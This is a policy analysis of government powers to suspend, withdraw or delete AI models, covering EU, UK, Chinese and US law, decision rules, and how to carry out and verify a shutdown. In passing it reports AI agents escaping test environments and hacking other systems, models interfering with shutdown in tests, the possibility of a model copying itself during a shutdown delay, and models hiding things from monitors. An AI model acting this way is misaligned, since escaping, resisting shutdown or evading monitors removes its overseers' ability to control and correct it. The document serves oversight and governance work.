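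Article 93 lets the Commission make three kinds of request. It can ask a provider to meet its ordinary duties under the act, such as documenting the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This last request is the most severe but has the least specific condition, since it only has to be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately, and a court would probably expect it to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

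The procedure is more careful than the one Anthropic went through in June. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model, including by accessing its source code. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. A provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but filing a case does not suspend the decision.

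The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, which leaves some uncertainty about what recalling a model would involve. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a hosted model, the natural reading is that withdrawal stops new customers in the EU from getting access and recall also cuts off existing ones. Neither requires the provider to delete the weights or stop serving customers elsewhere.

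The first real test of the Commission's powers may come from escapes like the one at Hugging Face. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said the Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models. An investigation could end in commitments or a fine without any request to withdraw a model.

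Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers these escapes. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. A company whose unreleased model escaped during a laboratory test therefore has a serious argument that the Commission has no authority over the incident.

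The Commission could reply that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. That duty would make little sense if everything that happened during development were exempt. The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a model that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. This argument is weaker, because the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an accident very well.

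The Commission's case may depend largely on whether the model has been released. Once a model is on the EU market, further testing no longer comes before release, so the exemption is hard to invoke. The case is much weaker for a model that no customer has ever used, and there would be nothing on the market to withdraw. The US House bill has the same gap for unreleased models.

### The UK proposals

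In the UK, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting energy, health, data centres and other essential services from cyberattack. The clause would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs as sponsors.

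The House of Commons debated Sobel's clause on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, mentioned the order to illustrate a different worry, that a foreign government's decisions could derail Britain's digital plans. The Commons voted down several other amendments and then passed the bill without a formal vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill did not include Sobel's clause.

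Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then proposed a stronger version in the House of Lords, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would let a minister act on reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had suffered a security or operational failure, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the failure, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk included a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life or large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister could act before that harm or disruption occurred.

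This version also covers preparation and recovery, which the US bill mostly leaves out. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials turned off a system themselves, its operator could go to the High Court, which could change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

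Failing to meet the requirements on preparation and recovery could bring up to two years in prison, but the clause does not expressly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order itself. Ministers could instead take powers to close premises or turn off systems when they believed an operator was breaking the other requirements or was about to. Those powers might work at a British data centre, but a company running its model from servers abroad could refuse to let anyone in.

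Clement-Jones proposed a separate amendment that would not depend on an emergency. It would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for frontier systems and inspect those systems. If a system posed a material risk to essential services and failed to meet the standards, the institute could require its provider to suspend or restrict it. Developers would know the rules in advance, whereas Anthropic did not in June. Another amendment, from Kidron and others, would require the makers of some AI products to get the institute's approval before release by showing that the products could not cross certain "red lines", such as evading shutdown. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can, so a strict reading might keep almost all of them off the market.

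On September 11, the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection when the threat is a foreign hacker using a foreign model, but it is less convincing when the faulty system is running in a British data centre or controlling part of a British power network, because turning it off there would stop at least that part of the damage.

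A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In August the government had also proposed powers over technology suppliers for the same bill, adapted from those it used to limit Huawei equipment in 5G networks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable installed equipment.

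If those powers covered an AI developer, ministers could use them to make British power companies and hospitals stop using its model without imposing any requirement on the developer. Other customers could keep using it. The process would also be more secretive than the kill switch that ministers rejected, because they would not have to name the developer publicly or send it a copy of the order. The developer could lose a large group of customers without being able to see the evidence against it or answer it.

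On October 19, the government proposed another amendment on AI and cyber security. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and consultation will follow. A critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

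That clause would help officials find out whether a model was dangerous, but the power to inspect and test a model doesn't include the power to shut it down. Smith worries that developers will respond by releasing models later in Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures predate the new clause and don't, on their own, show how much of the delay regulation caused. She also expected October 26 to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause.

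### China's suspension powers

Chinese regulators can already order a provider to suspend an AI service, mainly under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. When a provider violates the measures, regulators apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

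Providers must also act without an order when they discover illegal content. They must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. Illegal content includes material that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity, so this trigger for action covers political speech as well as physical danger. It gives officials far more discretion than a trigger based on deaths or loss of control.

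Earlier rules for "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, audio or video, let officials act before a violation. If officials find a significant information-security risk, they can require a provider to suspend updates, new user registrations or other services while it fixes the problem. They can apply the same measures to the companies that supply the provider's technology, including a model developer whose customers run the public-facing product. Neither US kill-switch proposal includes an equivalent power to act on a risk before it leads to an incident.

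The 2023 measures let the Cyberspace Administration tell other institutions to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it inside China. Blocking works well enough for controlling what people in one country can use, but the UK government dismissed that kind of national blocking as ineffective against a global danger, and the same limit applies here.

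The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could keep running a suspended model for internal research unless another law or order stopped it. The measures contain no procedure for storing or deleting the model's weights. A company can ask for administrative review of a suspension or sue in court, but the order generally stays in force in the meantime. The largest fines come from other laws and can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches of the personal-information law.

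### Deletion orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The closest precedent for compulsory permanent retirement comes from consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy algorithms or models built with improperly obtained data. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data would still benefit from having collected it unlawfully. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, covered any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from that data.

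The first well-known case about an AI model was against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. According to the FTC's complaint, the company used millions of facial images from customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology and misled some customers about when face recognition was active. A settlement finalized in 2021 gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those users' biometric information. It then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

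Later cases used the same remedy in other industries. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent, and paid a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete algorithms built from the images it had collected and tell third parties to do the same.

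These orders show that a US agency can make a company destroy a working model without compensating it. However, Everalbum, WW International and Rite Aid gave up their right to challenge the orders in court when they settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which was in bankruptcy, never answered the FTC's complaint. The models were also far smaller than a frontier model. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would be much more likely to fight an order to delete it, and could argue that deleting the whole model was disproportionate if the violation involved a small part of the training data.

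That argument would matter because of how the orders are worded. Everalbum had to delete anything developed "in whole or in part" with the users' information. Frontier developers train on large collections of text and images from many sources, so the same wording could require a developer to delete an entire model because of one unlawful dataset. It could also cover the developer's later models trained on the first one's outputs, depending on how a court interpreted "in part".

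To get an order, the FTC would need to show that a company had deceived people or treated them unfairly, for example by making false claims about a model's safety, and not just that the model was dangerous. It might then ask for deletion as part of the remedy, but that would go well beyond cases about improperly obtained data. The FTC's deletion orders are a useful template, but they probably provide no legal basis for acting against a model that a company built lawfully and described honestly, even if it turned out to be too dangerous to run.

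## Who should decide, and on what evidence

A US cabinet secretary, the European Commission and China's internet regulator each have, or may soon get, the power to take an AI system out of use. Whether any of them is the right body depends on how well it can compare the damage a system might do if it stays on with the damage of turning it off, usually in a hurry and with evidence that the owner disputes.

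### A rule for ordering a shutdown

A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Order a shutdown when

p × H × (1 − r) > C

where p is the probability that the harm happens while the system runs, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that rival systems would cause anyway, and C is the cost of the shutdown. All four have to cover the same period. The left-hand side is the harm that the shutdown can be expected to prevent. It includes r because attackers who lose one model may simply switch to another.

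Suppose testers find a jailbreak in a frontier model, and an authority is considering a 30-day suspension. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The authority estimates a 2% chance that attackers will use the model that month for a cyberattack costing $20 billion, and that 40% of this risk would remain during a suspension because attackers could use rival models instead. The suspension would then prevent 0.02 × $20 billion × 0.6, or $240 million, of expected harm. If it costs customers and the developer $150 million, the authority should go ahead.

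The developer might accept the figures for H and C but put p at 0.5% and r at 80%. On those estimates, the suspension would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. The table shows the expected harm prevented for several combinations.

| | r = 20% | r = 40% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5% | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| p = 2% | $320 million | $240 million | $80 million |
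| p = 5% | $800 million | $600 million | $200 million |

If the suspension costs $150 million, it is never worthwhile at the lowest p and always worthwhile at the highest. When p is 2%, whether it is worthwhile depends on whether r is above or below 62.5%.

Most real disputes will probably be about p and r. Past cyberattacks give some idea of H, and sales figures some idea of C, but p concerns an event that has not happened, and r concerns what attackers would do with somebody else's product. The June argument over Fable 5 fits this pattern. Anthropic used tests of rival models to argue, in effect, that r was close to 100%, while the officials' position implied that r was low and p was high. Nobody published an estimate of either. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* complained that outsiders could hardly tell which theory of control the government was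 applying, and even rough estimates of p and r, with reasons, would have helped.

Developers could also exploit r. If three companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully tell the authority that the other two would cause most of the harm anyway, and the rule might spare all three. The authority can avoid this by applying the rule to the three models together and basing r only on systems it can't reach.

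The rule works less well for the worst outcomes. If H is the death of millions of people, even a tiny p would justify turning off almost any model, and nobody can measure a p that small. One fix is to require some evidence about the particular system before multiplying, such as an incident or a test result that others have reproduced. For loss of control, r is usually lower than for misuse, since a system that has escaped its operator causes its own harm, though rival systems trained in similar ways could have the same fault.

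### Where the evidence comes from

In June the first evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the US government now has a kill switch for every reported vulnerability, whoever reports it. When one company reports a problem with another's model, somebody with no stake in the outcome should reproduce the result before anyone issues an order. For a jailbreak, that may take only a few hours.

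Government institutes such as CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK are well placed to do this because they can run the same tasks on several companies' models, which is probably the best way to estimate r. But CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that Fable 5 went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though both countries had reviewed it before its release. Testers can't try every attack in advance, so a clean review shouldn't protect a model forever. An authority that overrides its own testers should have to explain what they missed.

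Government laboratories have accidents too. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists the UK institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures in the summer of 2026.

Evaluators who work inside the companies can see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

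METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates what outside evaluators can establish. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and it wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An authority can't rely on an estimate of p that depends on limited capabilities once developers build more capable models.

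The arrangements also need changes before they can support shutdown orders. Both are voluntary, so a less cooperative developer could refuse. A publication delay that does little harm to ordinary research could be dangerous if an evaluator has just found that a model is hiding something from its monitors. Evaluators would need a legal right to send urgent findings straight to the authority, without redactions. METR's presence at both companies could also help with r if it were allowed to use what it learned at one when assessing the other.

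None of these evaluators is well placed to estimate C. The developer knows who its customers are, but it gains by exaggerating their losses. A regulator could ask hospitals, power companies and other critical users in advance how long they could manage without a particular model.

### Six possible deciders

The table compares the six main candidates. The ratings assume that each has the legal power to act and a competent staff, which is generous to most of them.

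| Decider | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence from the company | Independence from politics | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes or hours | Highest | None | Fairly high | Mainly to owners and, after harm, to courts |
| Minister or security agency | Hours | Depends on advisers | High | Low | To the legislature, but secrecy weakens it |
| Specialist regulator | Hours or days | High | Moderate; risk of capture | Moderate | Published reasons and appeals |
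| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Low | High | High | Published reasons and appeals |
| Technical panel | Days | High | Depends on members' ties | Fairly high | Weak |
| International body | Weeks or longer | Potentially high | High | Low; states bargain | Weak |

The developer can act fastest and knows the system best, and companies do sometimes stop. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. But a developer bears much of C while other people suffer most of H, so its estimates will tend to favour keeping the system on, even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic may well have been right in June that the jailbreak was minor, but outsiders had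 no good way to know, because that answer also suited the company.

A minister can act within hours, see secret intelligence about attackers and answer to a legislature for the result. Those are strong reasons to give ministers some emergency power, but ministers also have political enemies and can keep their evidence secret. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece on the June order, called export-control authority the fastest and least answerable instrument the administration had. Ministers also have little reason to consider harm to people abroad, who cannot vote against them. After the order, the UK government began assessing how British consumers and businesses would suffer if they lost access to frontier models, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Kahn.

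Some AI company leaders support a specialist regulator for their industry. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block models as soon as it was set up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers under federal supervision. It would start with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. Industry money could pay for good engineers, but a regulator that depends on a handful of companies for funding may hesitate to shut down one company's main product.

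These regulators also have to be set up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a separate proposal by OpenAI, points out that most of what that proposal needs to work, including its assessor institutions, does not exist yet. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release, as the government could under Anthropic's plan. A regulator with no staff and no tested procedures would be a poor choice in the next emergency, even if it compares well in the table.

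Courts are the most independent of the bodies that could decide, and judges are used to weighing disputed evidence. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to cut the power to an out-of-control system in the US is through the courts. An American judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but a full ruling takes far longer. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to review a Pentagon order against it on March 9, 2026, and the court ruled on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The review took 200 days on an expedited schedule, much longer than the 18 days the Fable 5 order lasted.

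An independent technical panel would probably estimate p and r better than anyone else outside the company. It would need standing members with security clearances, because recruiting experts after an incident would take too long. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a developer or own shares in one, so finding members without conflicts of interest would be hard. Technical expertise also doesn't settle whether avoiding a 2% risk of a huge cyberattack justifies cutting off millions of users, so somebody who answers to the public should make that choice.

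OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The US-led forum would certify companies and countries, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. An international body could act against rival systems in several countries at once and so reduce r, which is a large advantage. But governments would have to share evidence that some of them want to keep secret, and a country whose company leads the field would have a reason to delay. Such a body could be more useful for agreeing on tests before an emergency than for making decisions during one.

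A regulator should probably decide, with a panel estimating p, H and r and a court reviewing the result. Until that regulator exists, a minister will have to make the emergency decisions, so the limits on ministers are especially important.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 shows what can go wrong when a minister has a broad security power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from defence contracts. The designation tested how closely courts will examine a minister's claim that an AI company threatens national security. A shutdown order could depend on the same kind of claim, though this designation didn't turn any model off.

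The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both dangerous and essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

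Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and denied it a hearing before punishing it.

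On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The statute defines a supply chain risk partly through verbs such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that these verbs required hostile intent, but the majority held that they did not, and that the company's actions mattered more than its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

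The government had a serious concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could have done so, and the government's lawyer replied that it chose the designation because it had to act quickly. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* also reported that, about two months after the designation, the White House was developing guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and use new Anthropic models.

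On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Legislators shouldn't count on that, because if the September ruling stands, judges may read a loosely worded shutdown power broadly and then defer to the minister on the facts. A shutdown law would need to specify what conduct it covers, whether intent matters and which milder measures the authority must try first. It should also bar an agency from ordering a shutdown while it is negotiating a contract with the same company, since the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and used the designation as a threat to get better terms.

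### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Days before the June order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. A government agency or government-authorised private evaluators would have to test models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could act only on these risks, and the law would include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The proposal depends heavily on these protections, but Amodei doesn't say what they would be.

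In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that any agency with the power to approve models will probably favour established companies and punish ones the government dislikes. But he considers the informal system of June 2026 even worse, because a formal regulator would at least have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. He ends by asking Congress to create a statutory regime confined to significant risks, which is closer to Amodei's position than his opening suggests.

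Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also wants Congress to set standards and a process. He adds that the June letter was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Rozenshtein and the Cato Institute filed briefs for Anthropic in the supply chain case. Four months later, in another Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) found the kill-switch proposals still dangerously unclear about who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified.

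David Sacks objects more fundamentally. He compares Amodei's regulator to the DMV, the American driver-licensing office notorious for its queues. He argues that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers moved ahead, and that Anthropic would benefit from rules smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Amodei replies that the rules he supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food-safety regulation. That comparison doesn't help much, because a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier AI company and its survival rarely matters to cabinet secretaries.

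The objection about queues is a good one against requiring approval before release, but a power to shut down models already on sale creates no queue. Congress could adopt that power without requiring approval. Capture would still be a danger, since a large company with friends in government could try to get a rival's model turned off or its own spared. Sacks also says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", which is hard to reconcile with his defence of the June order, since that order left the decision to one cabinet secretary.

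### A short suspension, then a full hearing

An authority can act quickly on thin evidence if the action is brief and easy to reverse, but it should need much better evidence to retire a model permanently. In the earlier example, a 30-day suspension cost $150 million and prevented $240 million in expected harm. Suppose the authority now considers permanent retirement and looks a year ahead. If nobody fixes the fault and the risk stays at 2% a month, the chance of an attack during the year is about 22%. But rivals will be catching up, so r might average 70%, and retirement would then prevent about $1.3 billion in expected harm. If losing the model costs $3 billion, the authority should keep looking for a fix or a narrower restriction.

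A suspension also gives the authority time to find out what p really is, a benefit the rule leaves out. That justifies acting on a rough estimate, but only if somebody does the testing. A workable law might allow a suspension of up to 14 days on reasonable grounds, once an independent tester has reproduced the problem. If the problem is too dangerous or fast-moving to test first, the test could follow within a day. The company would see the evidence within 24 hours, though only a few cleared employees would see secret evidence. The suspension would end automatically unless a court extended it, and the authority couldn't renew it on the same evidence.

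Permanent retirement would follow a hearing at which the company could question the government's testers and present its own. The authority might have to meet the standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which in US law is stricter than "more likely than not". It would have to prove the facts behind its risk estimate, such as that the fault exists, that the developer has failed to fix it and that a milder restriction wouldn't work. It wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was likely, since a 2% chance of a large enough one can justify a shutdown.

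US drug law already separates the two decisions this way. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws a drug's approval, it normally has to offer the manufacturer a hearing. Since 1962, however, the health secretary has been able to suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary can't delegate the decision to suspend.

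The power appears to have led to only one suspension. In July 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He considered how severe and how likely the harm would be during the ordinary withdrawal process, whether that process would probably end in the drug's removal anyway, how a sudden removal would affect patients, and whether other measures could protect them. These factors are close to H, p and C, plus a check for milder options. None of them corresponds to r, presumably because a patient who stops taking one drug rarely gets the same injury from a competitor's, whereas an attacker may get the same help from another model. Califano gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. The FDA finished the ordinary withdrawal more than a year later.

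Such rare use may mean that the threat is usually enough, since drug companies often withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA presses them. It may also mean that secretaries are too reluctant to use the power, and that some drugs stayed on sale longer than they should have. An AI authority would probably need its emergency power more often than once in six decades, and could seldom wait 90 days. But requiring a senior official to decide personally, with an automatic hearing afterward, would make the power harder to use casually.

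## Carrying out a shutdown and checking that it happened

On June 12, about three and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic's status page announced the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), whose timestamps appear to be in UTC. About 35 minutes later, Amazon Web Services (AWS) told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic probably spent some of that time reading the letter and arguing with officials, but a company that had decided to comply and had nothing to hide still needed most of an evening to turn off two products.

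### Finding and stopping every copy

The first step is to list every place where the model runs. Fable 5, for example, was available through Anthropic's own products, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Some customers also have private installations, which run a model on isolated computers that the developer may be unable to reach remotely. The developer's internal use of the model for research, writing code or producing training data also belongs on the list, and is easy to overlook because no customer complains when it continues. The list should also include backups, versions saved during training and any copies the developer has lent to outside testers.

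Missing one machine can be expensive. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and forgot the eighth, where obsolete code began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven, which set off the same obsolete code there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

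With the list in hand, a developer could carry out an order as follows.

1. Freeze copying of the weights and stop the automatic deletion of records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. If a company deletes such data once the period ends, evidence of what led to an order could disappear within a month.
2. Cut the model off from its tools. An agent may hold passwords to email accounts, code repositories or payment systems, and programs it has started can keep running after the model stops.
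3. Stop inference, by refusing new requests and ending those in progress.
4. Revoke access for customers, cloud partners and the developer's own staff, so that nobody can simply restart the service.
5. Move the remaining copies of the weights into locked storage, or delete them if the order requires it and the appeals are over.
6. Confirm to the authority what stopped, where and at what time.

Step 3 can itself cause damage. AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5 as able to work on complex tasks for extended periods without intervention, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had never started. If the concern is misuse by a few customers, the order could allow an hour for other customers' running tasks to finish. That delay is riskier when the concern is loss of control, because the system may use the hour to copy itself elsewhere.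 Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the shutdown controls should run on computers that the model can't alter.

### What counts as the same model

An order that identified a model only by its product name would be easy to evade. If Commerce had named only Fable 5 in June, Mythos 5 could have stayed in use, even though it is the same model with fewer safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't define derived models. A model distilled from a covered one could cost far less than the bill's $100 million computing threshold. A court might count the original model's computing costs towards the total, but the bill doesn't require it to.

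*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) offers a better starting point by proposing a government database of frontier models organised into families. According to the paper, GPT-3 was already a group of eight models when OpenAI published it, and at least fifty could now go by that name. A new version would need full registration only if it clearly exceeded the family's most capable members, for example by 20% in size or training computation. For smaller updates, the developer would report only the version's name.

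That works for paperwork, but a shutdown order reverses the incentives. McKernon and colleagues worry that developers will put all their models into one family to avoid filing forms, but once an order can shut down a whole family, developers will want as many families as possible. The 20% rule would also be a poor test, since a model can grow by 20% and keep the fault that led to the order.

For a shutdown, it makes more sense to ask how the second model was made and whether it has the same fault. The table lists a suggested default for each kind of related model.

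| Relative of the model under order | Shares its weights? | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed, or sold with different safeguards | Yes, exactly | Covered |
| Fine-tuned or compressed | Yes, with changes | Covered until the owner shows that the fault is gone |
| Distilled | No | Suspended briefly while testers look for the fault |
| Trained separately by the same developer | No | Needs its own finding and order |

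Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples, to specialise it. Many customers' fine-tuned versions are small add-on files that do nothing without the original weights, so they stop when the original stops. Others are complete models that can run without the original, and the developer has to find each one. It is unclear who is responsible when a fine-tuned model causes harm. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that showing direct causation requires working out how the model, the data and the governance interacted. An authority can't wait for that analysis, so its shutdown order should bind both the developer and the company that did the fine-tuning.

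Distilled models are harder to judge because whether they share the original model's problem depends on the reason for the shutdown. If a model was shut down because it was too good at breaking into computers, a smaller model trained on its answers may have picked up some of that skill. If the problem was a flaw in one product's safety filter, the smaller model may be unaffected.

Inspectors can identify an exact copy of a model by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so inspectors would have to find altered copies by comparing the weights themselves, which stay numerically close to the original's after light fine-tuning. This comparison would not work for a distilled model, which is a separate model trained on the original's outputs, so inspectors would need its training records.

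### Developers, compute providers and buyers

To avoid relying on the developer alone, an authority can also send orders to the companies that supply the developer's computers, sell its model or use it.

| Who receives the order | What it can stop | Precision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service and internal use | One model, or one function | It may refuse or cheat |
| Compute provider | Whatever runs on the machines it rents out | Often a whole account or group of machines | Developers with their own data centres |
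| Distributor, such as a cloud marketplace | Sales on its platform | One model | Direct sales by the developer |
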